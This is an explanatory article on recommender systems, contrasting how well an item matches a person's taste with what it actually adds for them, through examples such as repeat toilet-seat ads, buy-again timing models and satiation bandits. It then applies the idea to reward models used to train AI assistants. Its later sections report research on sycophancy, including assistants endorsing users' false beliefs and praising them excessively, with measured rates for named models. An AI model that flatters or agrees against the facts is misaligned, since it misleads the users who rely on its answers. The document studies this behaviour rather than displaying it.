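# Matching Answers and Marginal Value in Recommender Systems and Reward Models

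## What a match score measures and what marginal value measures

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse in full, such as films, songs, hotels or household goods. Most of these systems predict what each person will like. Training an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude commonly involves a similar model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Either prediction can be right and still lead to something of no use to the person.

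A familiar example of a good match with no marginal value is an advertisement for toilet seats shown to someone who has just bought one. In April 2018 Jac Rayner tweeted about buying toilet seats from Amazon, and the tweet drew thousands of likes and replies. The Irish News' *Meet the Twitter poet replying to viral tweets in verse* (2018) reprinted one reply, a poem by Joe Daniels about a customer who finds one seat "quite enough" and then gets advertisements for more. The prediction of taste is right, because a shopper can hardly show interest in toilet seats more clearly than by buying one. But the advertisements are useless, because the customer doesn't need another seat.

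### How a recommender learns a match score

Suppose a film site lets people rate films from one to five stars. To predict Ana's rating for a film she has not rated, a nearest-neighbour recommender finds users whose past ratings were similar to hers and averages their ratings of that film, giving more weight to more similar users. If one neighbour with weight 0.8 gave five stars and another with weight 0.4 gave four, the prediction is (0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 4) / 1.2, or about 4.7. Researchers test the method by hiding some ratings and measuring how close the predictions come to them. Herlocker and colleagues (2004) did this in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, using 100,000 ratings that 943 people had given to 1,682 films. They hid ten ratings per person and compared how well 432 variants of the method predicted them.

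Many shops have no star ratings, only clicks and purchases. The recommender treats each click or purchase as a sign that the person liked the item, and training adjusts its scores until the items a person chose rank above the items the person passed over. The test instead hides a purchase, has the recommender produce a ranked list, and measures how near the top the hidden item comes.

Either way, the output is a match score, which measures how well an item fits a person without accounting for what that person already has, knows or would do anyway.

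A recommender treats the purchase of a toilet seat as a sign of liking, so it raises the scores of other seats that resemble it and appeal to the same customers. The usual test will not catch this mistake and may even reward it. The test hides one of a shopper's past clicks and checks whether the recommender can predict it. If a careful shopper looked at six seats before buying one, and one of those six clicks is hidden, a recommender that fills the page with toilet seats does well. Herlocker and colleagues wrote in 2004 that checking whether an algorithm can rediscover a person's past purchases "rewards algorithms that make the most obvious recommendations".

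### Marginal value

What the shopper wants from a suggestion is an improvement on the situation without it. Write S for what the person already has, knows or would do, and V(S) for how well off the person is in that situation, in whatever unit suits the case (money, enjoyment, the quality of a decision). The marginal value of an item a is then

V(S with a) − V(S).

Suppose the shopper's old seat broke on Monday. Ignoring prices, a working seat is worth £30 to the household, a bath mat £12 and a toilet brush £6. On Monday the seat has the highest match score and the highest marginal value, so a recommender that ranks by match correctly ranks it first. By Tuesday the new seat is in place and V(S) is £30, but the match scores haven't changed.

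| Item suggested on Tuesday | Match score | V(S with item) | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another toilet seat | 0.95 | £30 | £0 |
| Toilet brush | 0.60 | £36 | £6 |
| Bath mat | 0.40 | £42 | £12 |

The figures are illustrative, and the zero is a simplification. Some people would pay a pound or two for a spare, and a landlord with six flats has a different V. S also includes what the person would do without prompting. If the shopper already plans to buy the bath mat on Saturday, the mat belongs in S, and recommending it means the household gets it a few days sooner at most.

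A high match score can go with little or no marginal value in several ways:

- The need is met, as with the toilet seat; recommending another unit at that point is a repeat-purchase error, and models of repurchase timing try to predict when, if ever, the need returns.
- The person is sated: someone who has heard a song forty times this month enjoys the next play less, though their taste in music is the same as before.
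- A duplicate is present, so that a second guidebook to Lisbon adds little beside the first, however good it is.
- The outcome would have come anyway, which means that the recommendation's incremental effect, the change it causes in what the person does, is nil.
- The answer is already believed: the person's prior, the probability they gave the claim before hearing it, was close to certainty.

Recommending a familiar item can still be useful. Jannach and Zanker (2022), in *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems*, count reminders among the ways a recommender can help, for instance with consumables that a household buys repeatedly. Herlocker and colleagues cite work by Swearingen and Sinha in which people liked seeing some items they already knew, because recognisable suggestions gave them more confidence in the system. The familiar item makes a difference in both cases, because the household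 reorders in time or the customer takes the next, unfamiliar suggestion more seriously.

### An early complaint about accuracy

Recommender researchers noticed early that accurate recommendations aren't always useful. Herlocker and colleagues gave the example of a grocery recommender that suggests bananas to everyone. It is highly accurate, because almost everyone buys bananas, but shoppers see them in the store and have already decided whether to buy them. The Beatles' White Album is a worse recommendation, because most people who want it already own it and few people buy a second copy.

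One proposed remedy is to divide the probability that this person will like an item by the probability that an average person will. Bananas, at 0.95 for this person and 0.93 for the average person, score about 1. An obscure garage band, at 0.40 and 0.02, scores 20. The ratio corrects for popularity but not for ownership, so the band still scores 20 for a fan who already has its only record.

Two years later McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) made the complaint more harshly in *Being accurate is not enough*, calling the field's narrow focus on accuracy misguided and even detrimental because the recommendations that do best on standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful. They described their arguments as informal. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) gives an example of the problem, an online travel agency that recommends places the customer has already visited. A 2001 study by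 Turpin and Hersh, described by Herlocker and colleagues, offers some experimental support. Half the subjects used a basic search engine and half used a state-of-the-art one. The state-of-the-art engine returned significantly more accurate results, but the two groups were about equally successful at their tasks.

The 2006 criticism changed practice less than one might expect. Jannach and Adomavicius (2016), in *Recommendations with a Purpose*, reviewed 63 long papers from two years of the field's main conference and found that about 85% used an accuracy measure, while about 20% aimed at diversity, novelty or something similar. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, think the criticism still holds and repeat that models get credit for finding items the user had already found, whether or not better ones were available. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations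 in activity-travel behavior* (2026) likewise describes measures such as click-through rate and ranking accuracy as the dominant way to evaluate a recommender. Part of the reason is surely that anyone with a file of past ratings can compute accuracy, while measuring marginal value requires knowing what people own and what they would have done otherwise, which the file usually doesn't show.

Asking people which recommender they prefer doesn't reliably show which one helps them more, either. Swearingen and Sinha's subjects liked Amazon's recommender more than MediaUnbound's and were more willing to buy from Amazon, but they rated MediaUnbound's as more useful. Herlocker and colleagues suggest that Amazon's heavier use of familiar items may explain the difference. If so, people can prefer a system that is less useful to them, which matters for AI assistants because their training depends heavily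 on what people say they prefer.

### How a reward model scores answers

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a passage, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers commonly turn it into one with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts by collecting preference data. A rater reads a prompt x and two answers and marks the better one. The rater may be the user who wrote the prompt, but is often a paid annotator who has never met that user, and developers sometimes use another language model instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the labels as ground truth, because raters work under time pressure, reasonable raters disagree, and a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

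The next step is to train a reward model on these choices. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(y beats y') = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

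Suppose one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The loss for a pair is −log of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer, which is 0.31 if that was the first answer and 1.31 if it was the second. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores nearly three times as much here as an expected one (0.73 against 0.27). After many thousands of pairs, the scores reproduce the raters' choices as well as the model allows. Developers can then train the assistant to give higher-scoring answers, or have it draft several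 answers and send the one with the highest score.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between scores matters. If two answers score 102 and 101, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred, the same as if they scored 2 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the raw score should not be read as an absolute measure of utility.

One is reassuring. Two answers to the same prompt go to the same person, so V(S) is the same for both, and it drops out of the difference between their marginal values:

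[V(S with y) − V(S)] − [V(S with y') − V(S)] = V(S with y) − V(S with y').

A rater who always chose the answer that left the user better off would therefore rank answers by marginal value without having to estimate V(S). The Bradley-Terry formula allows r to be more than a match score, but r becomes only a match score if S is missing. The reward model's input is the prompt and the answer, so what the user knows can affect the score only as far as the prompt reveals it. A rater who is not the user has to guess the rest.

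A forced choice between two answers has no option for "neither adds anything". Asking the shopper which of two more toilet seats is better gives good evidence about how the seats compare, but doesn't show whether the shopper wants one.

### Agreement, information and sycophancy

For assistants, the question is whether training on human preferences gives higher reward to answers that match what the user already believes than to answers that add something.

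An answer can agree with a user and still be informative, though agreement is easy to confuse with a lack of information. Suppose a user writes that their bread keeps coming out flat and that they think the yeast is old. One answer only agrees. Another agrees and suggests stirring a spoonful of the yeast into warm sugar water, where live yeast should foam within about ten minutes. Both answers match the user's belief, but the second gives the user something to act on. Even the bare agreement may help a user who was only 60% sure. Its value of information is the expected improvement in the user's decision from receiving the message before making it. A contradiction without reasons might not help anyone.

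Sycophancy, by contrast, is agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. Researchers define it differently. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a narrow definition that suits measurement. They count how often a model's answers endorse something false that the user has stated or implied in the prompt. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) does not require a factual error. It classes an answer as sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift damages some part of what the paper calls epistemic integrity, such as the answer's grounding in fact, its scrutiny of the premise or its caution. Warmth, genuine agreement and changes of position in response to new evidence do not qualify by themselves.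 The researchers have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is hard to say how consistently people would apply it on a larger scale.

A model can praise users even while telling them they are wrong. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure how far the praise in an answer exceeds what the user's contribution warrants, given its quality and the user's expected ability. Praise for solving a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer but not for a five-year-old. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's answers and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. It was concentrated in subjects with no answer key, and Sonnet 4.6's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry questions. They accept that what counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced schoolteachers who judged the same answers agreed with each other only moderately.

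The flat bread example shows how sycophancy differs from a lack of marginal value. If the yeast is old and the baker was already sure of it, an answer that only agrees is accurate and not sycophantic, but it has no marginal value, like the second toilet seat. If the yeast is fine and the kitchen is too cold, an assistant that blames the yeast because the baker did is sycophantic, and its answer has negative marginal value because the baker throws out good yeast and keeps getting flat bread.

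## Recommending what a person has just bought

A recommender that suggests more toilet seats to someone who has just bought one treats the purchase as evidence of taste, even though it ended the customer's need. Bhagat, Muralidharan and colleagues explain in *Buy It Again* (2018) that most recommendations on Amazon and similar sites are based on similarity to products the customer has bought, viewed or rated.

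Recommending items from the category a customer is viewing works well before a purchase. Jannach, Ludewig and Lerche (2017), in *Session-based Item Recommendation in E-Commerce*, studied a year of records from the fashion retailer Zalando. Among frequent customers, a click on a recommended item led to a purchase 2.8% of the time when the item was in the same category as the one they were viewing, and 1.2% of the time otherwise. A customer looking at boots is probably still choosing a pair, and has probably finished choosing after buying one.

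Amazon says in *Recommendations*, an undated help page, that when it recommends an item the customer has already bought, the item is probably a different edition, such as the paperback of a book the customer has in hardcover. Amazon filters out most other editions but misses a few. This explains why it might recommend a second copy of a novel, but not why it would recommend a second toilet seat, since a seat from another maker is a different product that a filter for bought titles wouldn't remove.

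Researchers have usually excluded bought items too. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a review of 135 studies of recommenders that take account of prices, profits and similar factors, notes that recommendations traditionally come from items the customer has never interacted with. This rule excludes the toothpaste that a customer will need again next month, but still allows other toilet seats to be recommended to someone who has just bought one. To do better, a recommender has to model which products meet the same need and how long a purchase will meet it.

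### Counting what the customer has bought

*Utilizing marginal net utility for recommendation in e-commerce* (Wang and Zhang, 2011) was an early proposal to rank a shop's products by marginal net utility, which is the extra satisfaction a customer would get from buying one more unit, minus the price. After the first purchase, the extra satisfaction falls steeply for phones and computers but hardly at all for nappies and pet food.

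*Economic Recommender Systems* gives the core of their utility function as

utility = ρ · q^ξ

Here ρ is how much the customer values the product, q is the number of units bought so far, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the recommender learns for each product from purchase records. The marginal net utility of one more unit at price p is therefore

ρ · [(q + 1)^ξ − q^ξ] − p.

With ξ at 1, every unit is worth as much as the one before. As ξ gets closer to 0, the first unit accounts for nearly all of the value. Some invented figures show the difference:

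| Unit | Phone (ρ = £400, ξ = 0.1, price £300) | Pack of nappies (ρ = £12, ξ = 0.95, price £9) |
|---|---|---|
| First | +£100 | +£3.00 |
| Second | −£271 | +£2.18 |
| Third | −£282 | +£1.89 |

A recommender should rank a phone above nappies for a parent who has no phone. Once the parent has bought the phone, the recommender should rank nappies first, even though the parent likes the phone as much as before.

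The formula handles substitutes poorly because it counts units of a single product. If a customer bought a Samsung phone yesterday, q is still zero for every other make, and those phones keep their full value. Wang and Zhang clearly had substitutes in mind, since they write that people rarely buy "the same or similar product" again soon, but including substitutes requires counting purchases across a whole group of products. *Economic Recommender Systems* describes a later utility function that learns, for each pair of products, how much having more of one changes the value of the other.

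The count also never goes down. With the figures above, nappies score below zero after about 110 packs, even though the baby has used most of them, and a second phone still scores −£271 when the first one breaks six years later. *Session Aware Recommender System In E-Commerce*, a University of California, Santa Cruz dissertation that develops the same utility framework, also accounts for time. It uses a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, to estimate the probability that a customer will buy a particular product at a particular time.

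### How long a purchase lasts

Yi, Hsieh and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Demand-Aware Recommendation*, put time into the score itself. They separate form utility, which is how much a person wants the item as such, from time utility, which depends on whether this is the moment to buy one. The score is

x − max(0, d − t)

where x is the form utility, d is the usual number of days between purchases in the item's category, and t is the number of days since the customer last bought anything in that category. Suppose d is 300 for televisions. The day after a customer buys one, every television in the shop loses 299 points, whatever its make. The penalty shrinks by a point a day and reaches zero on day 300. Training aims for a score of at least 1 at the moment of an actual purchase, so a penalty that runs into the hundreds is in practice a ban until the last day or two.

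Yi and colleagues also argue that an ordinary recommender can't learn this pattern from purchase data. Such systems assume that a few factors, such as a liking for modern design, explain most of the table of who wants what. They simulated 50 customers and 100 durable goods, generating tastes from 10 factors. After they subtracted the time penalty, describing the table took 50 factors, the maximum for a table of that size. The simulation probably overstates the difficulty, because it draws a separate random penalty for each customer and item, whereas in their actual model all the items in a category share one. A shop with hundreds of categories would still have the problem.

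The model learns both d and people's tastes from purchase records. On a sample of 300 Amazon reviewers, it estimated d at 326 days for car products, 271 for patio and garden, 94 for office products, and zero for groceries, beauty and baby products. Those estimates are plausible, but it also gave 158 days for digital music and only 38 for musical instruments, which is hard to reconcile with how long either lasts. Yi and colleagues point out that the dates are of reviews, not purchases, and that the categories are broad. For example, a driver who buys wiper blades may well want floor mats the next day.

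They then ran the model on 72 million Amazon reviews, the latest from July 2014. On average, it ranked the item a person went on to review in the top 16.7% of candidates, compared with the top 27.3% for the better of two standard methods that ignore timing. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from timing. Some of the learned durations were much shorter on the full data than on the sample, because the estimate tends towards the shortest gap that anyone in the data leaves between purchases. A few people who review two durable goods within days of each other can therefore shorten the estimate for everyone. The model still did better than the standard methods, which Yi and colleagues attribute to its not treating a missing purchase as firm evidence of dislike.

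### Amazon's Buy It Again

For products that people do buy repeatedly, the question is when to suggest them. In January 2014 Bhagat and colleagues, who work at Amazon, looked at popular shopping sites and found no feature that recommended products from a customer's own purchase history. They set out to build one, and split the problem in two:

P(t) ≈ Q × R(t)

Q is the probability that the customer ever buys the product again, and R(t) describes how that probability is distributed over t, the time since the last purchase. A toilet seat has a low Q, while paper towels have a higher Q and an R(t) that might peak at around two months. Bhagat and colleagues estimate Q by dividing the number of customers who bought a product more than once by the number who bought it at all, and they drop any product whose estimate falls below a threshold.

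A score based on how often a customer has bought a product, fading with time, is a poor guide to when the customer needs more. It is highest immediately after a purchase, when the customer has plenty, and lowest when the customer is running out.

Their four models differ mainly in how they handle time. The repeat customer probability model ranks products by Q alone, without using time. For each product, the aggregate time distribution model calculates each repeat buyer's average gap between purchases and fits a curve to those averages. It then ranks products by the height of each curve at the time since the current customer last bought that product.

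The Poisson-gamma model, which comes from marketing research of the 1950s, estimates the customer's own rate of buying as

(k + α) / (t + β)

where k is the number of purchases and t is now the time since the first one. The constants α and β summarise how often other customers rebuy the product, and keep the estimate from swinging wildly for someone with only two purchases. The trouble is that a new purchase adds one to k while t has barely moved, so the estimated rate jumps just after the customer has stocked up. This is the fault of the fading score again.

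The modified Poisson-gamma model changes the denominator to

(time from first to last purchase) + 2 × |average gap − time since last purchase| + β.

The middle term is zero when the customer is exactly due to buy again, so the rate peaks then and is lower before and after. Once twice the average gap between purchases has passed, the model goes back to the original formula. It also takes Q into account.

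Bhagat and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who has bought paper towels four times in a year, most recently a week ago, and laundry detergent three times, most recently three months ago. The Poisson-gamma model scores the towels 5/14, or 0.36, and the detergent 4/15, or 0.27, so it recommends towels even though the customer bought some a week ago. The modified model scores the towels 5/20, or 0.25, and the detergent 4/14, or 0.29, so it recommends detergent.

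To compare the models on real purchases, the researchers held back the most recent week of Amazon data and counted how many of each model's top three suggestions the customer bought again that week.

| Model | First choice in the example | Precision compared with the simplest model | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat customer probability | Towels | Baseline | No |
| Aggregate time distribution | Detergent | +8.2% | Yes |
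| Poisson-gamma | Towels | +32.3% | No |
| Modified Poisson-gamma | Detergent | +36.5% | Yes |

The Poisson-gamma model peaks at the wrong time, yet it did far better offline than the aggregate model, which gets the timing right but does not account for the individual customer's habits. Amazon never tried the Poisson-gamma model on the public because the company's internal beta customers complained that it and the simplest model recommended products too early. The offline test could not detect this problem because it counts a suggestion made seven weeks too early as an ordinary miss, no worse than a product the customer happened not to need that week.

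The live tests ran for 14 days each on Amazon's page of personalised recommendations. Adding a Buy It Again row that used the aggregate model, often in place of another row, raised click-through on the page by 7.1%. Switching the row to the modified Poisson-gamma model added another 1.3%. Bhagat and colleagues say that purchases also rose but give no figures, and some of the people who clicked would no doubt have reordered anyway. The tests are at least eight years old, so they are better evidence of how the error arises than of how often Amazon makes it today.

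### Reminders of things seen but not bought

Items that a customer has viewed but not bought are a different case, because the customer may still need them. In the Zalando records, customers had already viewed about 10% of the recommended items. Among recommendations that led to a purchase, the share was 44%. Jannach and colleagues caution that these customers may have been about to buy the items and used the recommendation as a convenient link back to them.

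They therefore ran a field experiment on China-Gadgets, a German site that reviews gadgets and links to Chinese shops that sell them. For three months the site randomly assigned visitors to one of five recommendation methods, and the analysis covers about 49,000 people who came at least twice. A recommendation counted as a success if the visitor clicked on it and then followed the link to the shop. The simplest method listed the items the visitor had viewed most recently, and it had the highest success rate, 0.34%. The second-best method recommended items similar to those the visitor had viewed before, and about 83% of its suggestions were also reminders. A standard machine-learning recommender came fourth.

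Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence than the Zalando records, although it measured visits to a shop rather than sales. The site's layout may also have contributed to the result. China-Gadgets shows its reviews as a news feed, so older items drop out of view and a link back to them is more useful than it would be in a shop with a good search box. The experiment also does not show whether retargeting works. Retargeting uses advertisements on other sites to show people items they have already viewed, and they may not be shopping when they see those advertisements.

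Once a customer buys something, reminders about the similar items they viewed become repeat-purchase errors. If someone compares six pairs of shoes and orders one, the other five are still the most recently viewed items. Jannach and colleagues tried a filter that stops all reminders from a category after the customer buys something in it, and resumes them if the customer browses that category again. They tested it on Zalando sessions that ended in a purchase, and counted how often the item the customer bought was among a method's top ten reminders.

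When the methods had data only from the customer's six previous sessions, the filter raised the hit rate of one method from 21.0% to 29.3% and that of another from 31.9% to 35.3%. When the methods also had data on what the customer had viewed in the current session, the filter slightly lowered the hit rates of the same two methods, from 69.7% to 68.1% and from 58.8% to 56.1%. This is probably because the current session already shows what the customer is looking for, which leaves little for the filter to add.

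### Whether a recent buyer is a good prospect after all

One defense of the toilet seat advertisements is that the algorithm is predicting correctly. Some people return a seat that doesn't fit and need another. Others have a second bathroom or a second home, or like the seat enough to buy one for their parents. Almost nobody else wants a toilet seat in any given week. Suppose that one shopper in 1,000 buys a seat in an average week, but one in 50 of those who bought one the week before buys another. Recent buyers are then 20 times as likely to buy a seat as the average shopper, even though 98% of them don't.

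Some evidence supports this. Bhagat and colleagues found repeat purchases in electronics and computing as well as groceries, with HDMI cables and memory cards as examples. Yi and colleagues regard it as rare for someone to review two durable goods in quick succession, but enough people did so to distort the durations the team estimated. The defence, however, depends on comparing recent buyers of a durable product with shoppers in general, which neither team did.

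The Zalando filter comes closest to a test, and its results are mixed. If a recent purchase made another one in the same category especially likely, removing the category should have made recommendations worse in both set-ups. It improved them in the one where the recommender had only past sessions to go on, which is roughly a shop's position when a customer returns. Fashion is also a hard case for the filter, because people buy several shirts or pairs of shoes. Jannach and colleagues report similar results for data from China-Gadgets and from TMall, a large Chinese marketplace similar to Amazon, although one might expect the results to differ where more of the purchases are one-offs.

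Even if the 20-fold figure were right, it would not be enough to justify recommending another seat. It compares different people's interest in one product, which helps a seat manufacturer decide whom to advertise to. But a shop with room to show a customer one product needs to compare that customer's interest in different products. If the customer has a one in 50 chance of buying another seat and a one in 10 chance of buying a bath mat, the shop should show the mat, even if the customer is far more likely than other people to buy a seat.

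The customers who do want a second seat still have no working seat in the bathroom, which the purchase record alone doesn't show. For a household whose first seat didn't fit, the next one has its full marginal value of £30. The shop can often identify these customers because they have asked for a return or gone back to looking at seats. It could show seats to them and bath mats to everyone else.

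## Satiation, or liking that falls with repetition

Satiation is a fall in enjoyment with repeated exposure, which a pause often reverses. Someone who has heard a favourite song four times this afternoon still wants to hear it, but less right now, and will probably enjoy it as much as ever after a few days' rest. By contrast, a household that has just fitted a new toilet seat has no use for another.

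The two cases look much alike in a recommender's records. In both, the match score stays high while the marginal value drops and later comes back. But a seat becomes worth buying again when the old one breaks, so a shop can estimate repurchase timing from how long the product lasts. A song regains its value after the listener has had a rest from it, so a music service has to estimate how quickly people tire of a song and how quickly their liking returns.

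### Bandits whose payoffs recover

Researchers often treat repeated recommendation as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, doesn't know which pays best on average, and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each play used to test a doubtful machine leaves one fewer for the best machine so far. For a music service, the machines are songs, a play is a recommendation, and the payoff is the listener's enjoyment. A simple strategy, explore-then-commit, tries each option in turn for a while, then sticks with the one that had the highest average payoff.

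This makes sense under the standard assumption that each machine's average payoff never changes, but with songs it leads to playing the same song repeatedly.

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, drop the assumption. In their model every item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and changes at each step:

new s = γ · (s + u)

Here u is 1 if the person has just had the item and 0 otherwise, and γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The enjoyment the item gives is

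b − λ · s

where b is the enjoyment when the item is fresh and λ is how strongly satiation reduces it. The full model also adds some random variation to s.

Suppose b is 10, γ is 0.5 and λ is 4, and a listener hears a song at four steps in a row and then takes a break from it.

| Step | Played? | Satiation s | Enjoyment from a play at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 8 |
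| 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.88 | 6.5 |
| 5 | No | 0.94 | 6.25 |
| 6 | No | 0.47 | 8.1 |
| 7 | No | 0.23 | 9.1 |
| 8 | No | 0.12 | 9.5 |

Each repeat lowers enjoyment by less than the one before, and if the song kept repeating, enjoyment would settle at 6. Most of the recovery comes in the first two steps of rest. A match score that ignored the listener's recent history would stay at 10 throughout.

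If γ is 0.8 instead, satiation builds up further, and the sixth play in a row scores −0.8. Liu and colleagues point out that negative values make sense if zero stands for recommending nothing. A negative score then means the listener would prefer silence to hearing the song again.

A greedy policy always recommends the item that would give the most enjoyment right now. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the best policy when all the items have the same b, γ and λ and there is no random variation. The most rested item is then always the most enjoyable, so the policy cycles through the items in a fixed order, and the recommender doesn't need to know the three values. This fits an old finding in marketing research that shoppers switch between brands even after researchers control for price, design and promotion.

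When the items differ, a greedy policy can bring a favourite back too soon. With a second song in the example (b = 7.5, same γ and λ) and time for three plays, the greedy policy plays the favourite (10), the favourite again (8) and then the second song (7.5), for a total of 25.5. Putting the second song in the middle gives 10, 7.5 and 9, or 26.5, because the favourite gets a rest between plays. To find this order, the recommender has to plan ahead and accept 7.5 at the second step when 8 is available.

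The computation needed for planning grows quickly, because there are about 95 trillion ways to fill 20 slots from five songs. Liu and colleagues suggest planning a few steps at a time, which generally does better than the greedy policy and takes far less computation than planning the whole sequence. A recommender that doesn't know how fast people tire of each item also has to learn it. Their algorithm for this begins by playing each item repeatedly and measuring how enjoyment falls, so it bores listeners during this initial stage.

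### Evidence that people tire and recover

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard assumption that a person's liking for a genre is fixed. Paid crowdworkers read 50 comics and rated each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, one each for family, office, gags, conservative politics and liberal politics. One group of 40 people read the genres in rotation. Another group of 38 read the same comics in blocks, finishing all ten from one genre before starting the next. If liking were fixed, each genre's average rating should be about the same in both groups.

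Rotation raised the average rating for three of the five genres within a session of less than half an hour, by 0.57 points for liberal politics, 0.45 for conservative politics and 0.29 for family comics. The differences for gags and office comics were too small to distinguish from chance.

These averages combine two groups of readers with opposite results. People who read comics less than daily rated every genre higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers rated every genre higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. With only 16 to 23 people in each subgroup, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but a sample with more daily readers might well have reversed the overall result.

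The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on order, but weaker evidence that satiation is the reason. In the blocked order, people saw each genre's comics together, so they rated the last genre after reading 40 other comics and may have been tired of the task. Liu and colleagues offer satiation as one of many possible explanations.

Ignoring the effect also did little harm. Other participants got their comics from ordinary bandit algorithms, which assume fixed tastes. One of these, explore-then-commit, averaged 324 total points per reader, compared with 317 for rotation and 302 for blocks. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and totals varied widely between readers.

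Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015), in *Just in Time Recommendations*, studied boredom over months instead of minutes. Kapoor's doctoral thesis, *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention* (2014), describes the work in detail. It uses listening records from the music site Last.fm, which show when people played a song but not how much they enjoyed it, so the model infers boredom from the gaps between plays, counted in listening sessions. In the model, a listener is either sensitised to a song, with short gaps between plays, or bored with it, with long ones. Each state lasts for a while before the listener switches to the other. Few listeners played any one song even ten times in the three months of training data, so Kapoor grouped songs by how often each listener played them and fitted one model per group.

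In the fitted model's sensitisation state, a listener is most likely to return to a song just after playing it, and the chance then falls. In the boredom state, the chance rises to a peak and then declines, as one would expect if liking recovers and the listener later forgets the song.

Kapoor then had the model suggest ten familiar songs for each session in the following month. Listeners played 16.4% of them, compared with 13.3% for the best alternative, a score that adds up past plays and gives recent ones more weight. Like the score that recommends paper towels to someone who has just stocked up, it ranks a song higher right after the listener has played it, when they may want it less.

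The model's advantage was greatest for songs it had placed in the boredom state. Listeners played 5.1% of its suggestions from that group, compared with 2.2% for the recency score. For songs in the sensitisation state, the figures were 19.6% and 18.5%. Even the model was wrong about 19 times in 20 for songs in the boredom state, so predicting when a listener will come back to a song is evidently much harder than predicting that they will.

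Records like these may not show boredom at all. *Modeling user consumption sequences* presents a simple model of repeated choice that leaves out boredom but still reproduces its apparent growth before people abandon an item. The cause is a selection effect. If researchers pick out songs that people stopped playing and look backwards, plays can seem to become less frequent before the end even when only chance is at work. This explains why people seem to drift away from songs better than it explains why they return, which is where Kapoor's model gains most. But a long gap could also mean that the listener was busy with a new album and never tired of the old song.

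### Wanting repetition and tiring of novelty

People often want things they already know, so a recommender that avoided satiation by suggesting only new things would often miss what they want. In *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014) examined records including YouTube viewing, clicks on Wikipedia and Google Maps, and location check-ins, and observed that "a lot of consumption is repeat consumption". In Kapoor's Last.fm data, an average of 77% of listening was to familiar items. This is compatible with satiation, because someone can tire of a song for a week and still spend most of their listening time on old favourites.

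Liking can also grow with exposure. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that repeatedly offers a person a menu of items. Each choice changes how likely the person is to choose the same item later. Some of their results assume that preference for an item generally increases with familiarity, which they describe as a common assumption in the field. Their work is mathematical, and they don't test whether people behave this way.

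Both patterns may hold at different stages. Kapoor cites psychological research in which moderate exposure increases liking and heavy repetition reduces it. For example, someone might start to like a song after three plays and be tired of it by the thirtieth. The rebounding model can't represent the first stage because, apart from random variation, its first play is always the best. Daily comic readers might have rated blocks higher because their liking was still growing.

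Recommendations can also be too novel. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define exploration saturation as the point at which more unfamiliar or varied recommendations stop helping a user. They ran four standard recommenders on a million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and 19 million song plays by 1,000 Last.fm users. They measured exploration by how evenly the recommendations were spread across categories, and usefulness mainly by whether the list contained the item the user went on to choose.

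On Last.fm, one recommender did steadily worse as its lists became more varied. Another improved at first and then levelled off, and a third scored close to zero at every level of variety. On MovieLens, the curves were flatter and most of the gains came early. Users with short histories reached saturation sooner than users with long ones. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that pushing novelty equally on everyone could disadvantage newer users.

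These results don't show that people tire of novelty, because nobody in the data saw the recommendations. The measure of usefulness also favours narrow lists, as does the test that rewards a page full of toilet seats. A list that covers many categories has less room for the category the person was about to choose from. The finding about short histories may be partly an artefact of how Ayiku and colleagues define saturation. They place a user's saturation point at the first increase in exploration that brings no gain. A user with few records can easily have no correct predictions at either of the first two levels, so the method records no gain.

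### Whether people tire of agreeable assistants

No study has settled whether people tire of an assistant that agrees with them or flatters them. The question matters for training because a rater who judges an answer in isolation is like a listener hearing a song for the first time. In the rebounding model's terms, the preference data would record the base reward b and miss any later fall in liking.

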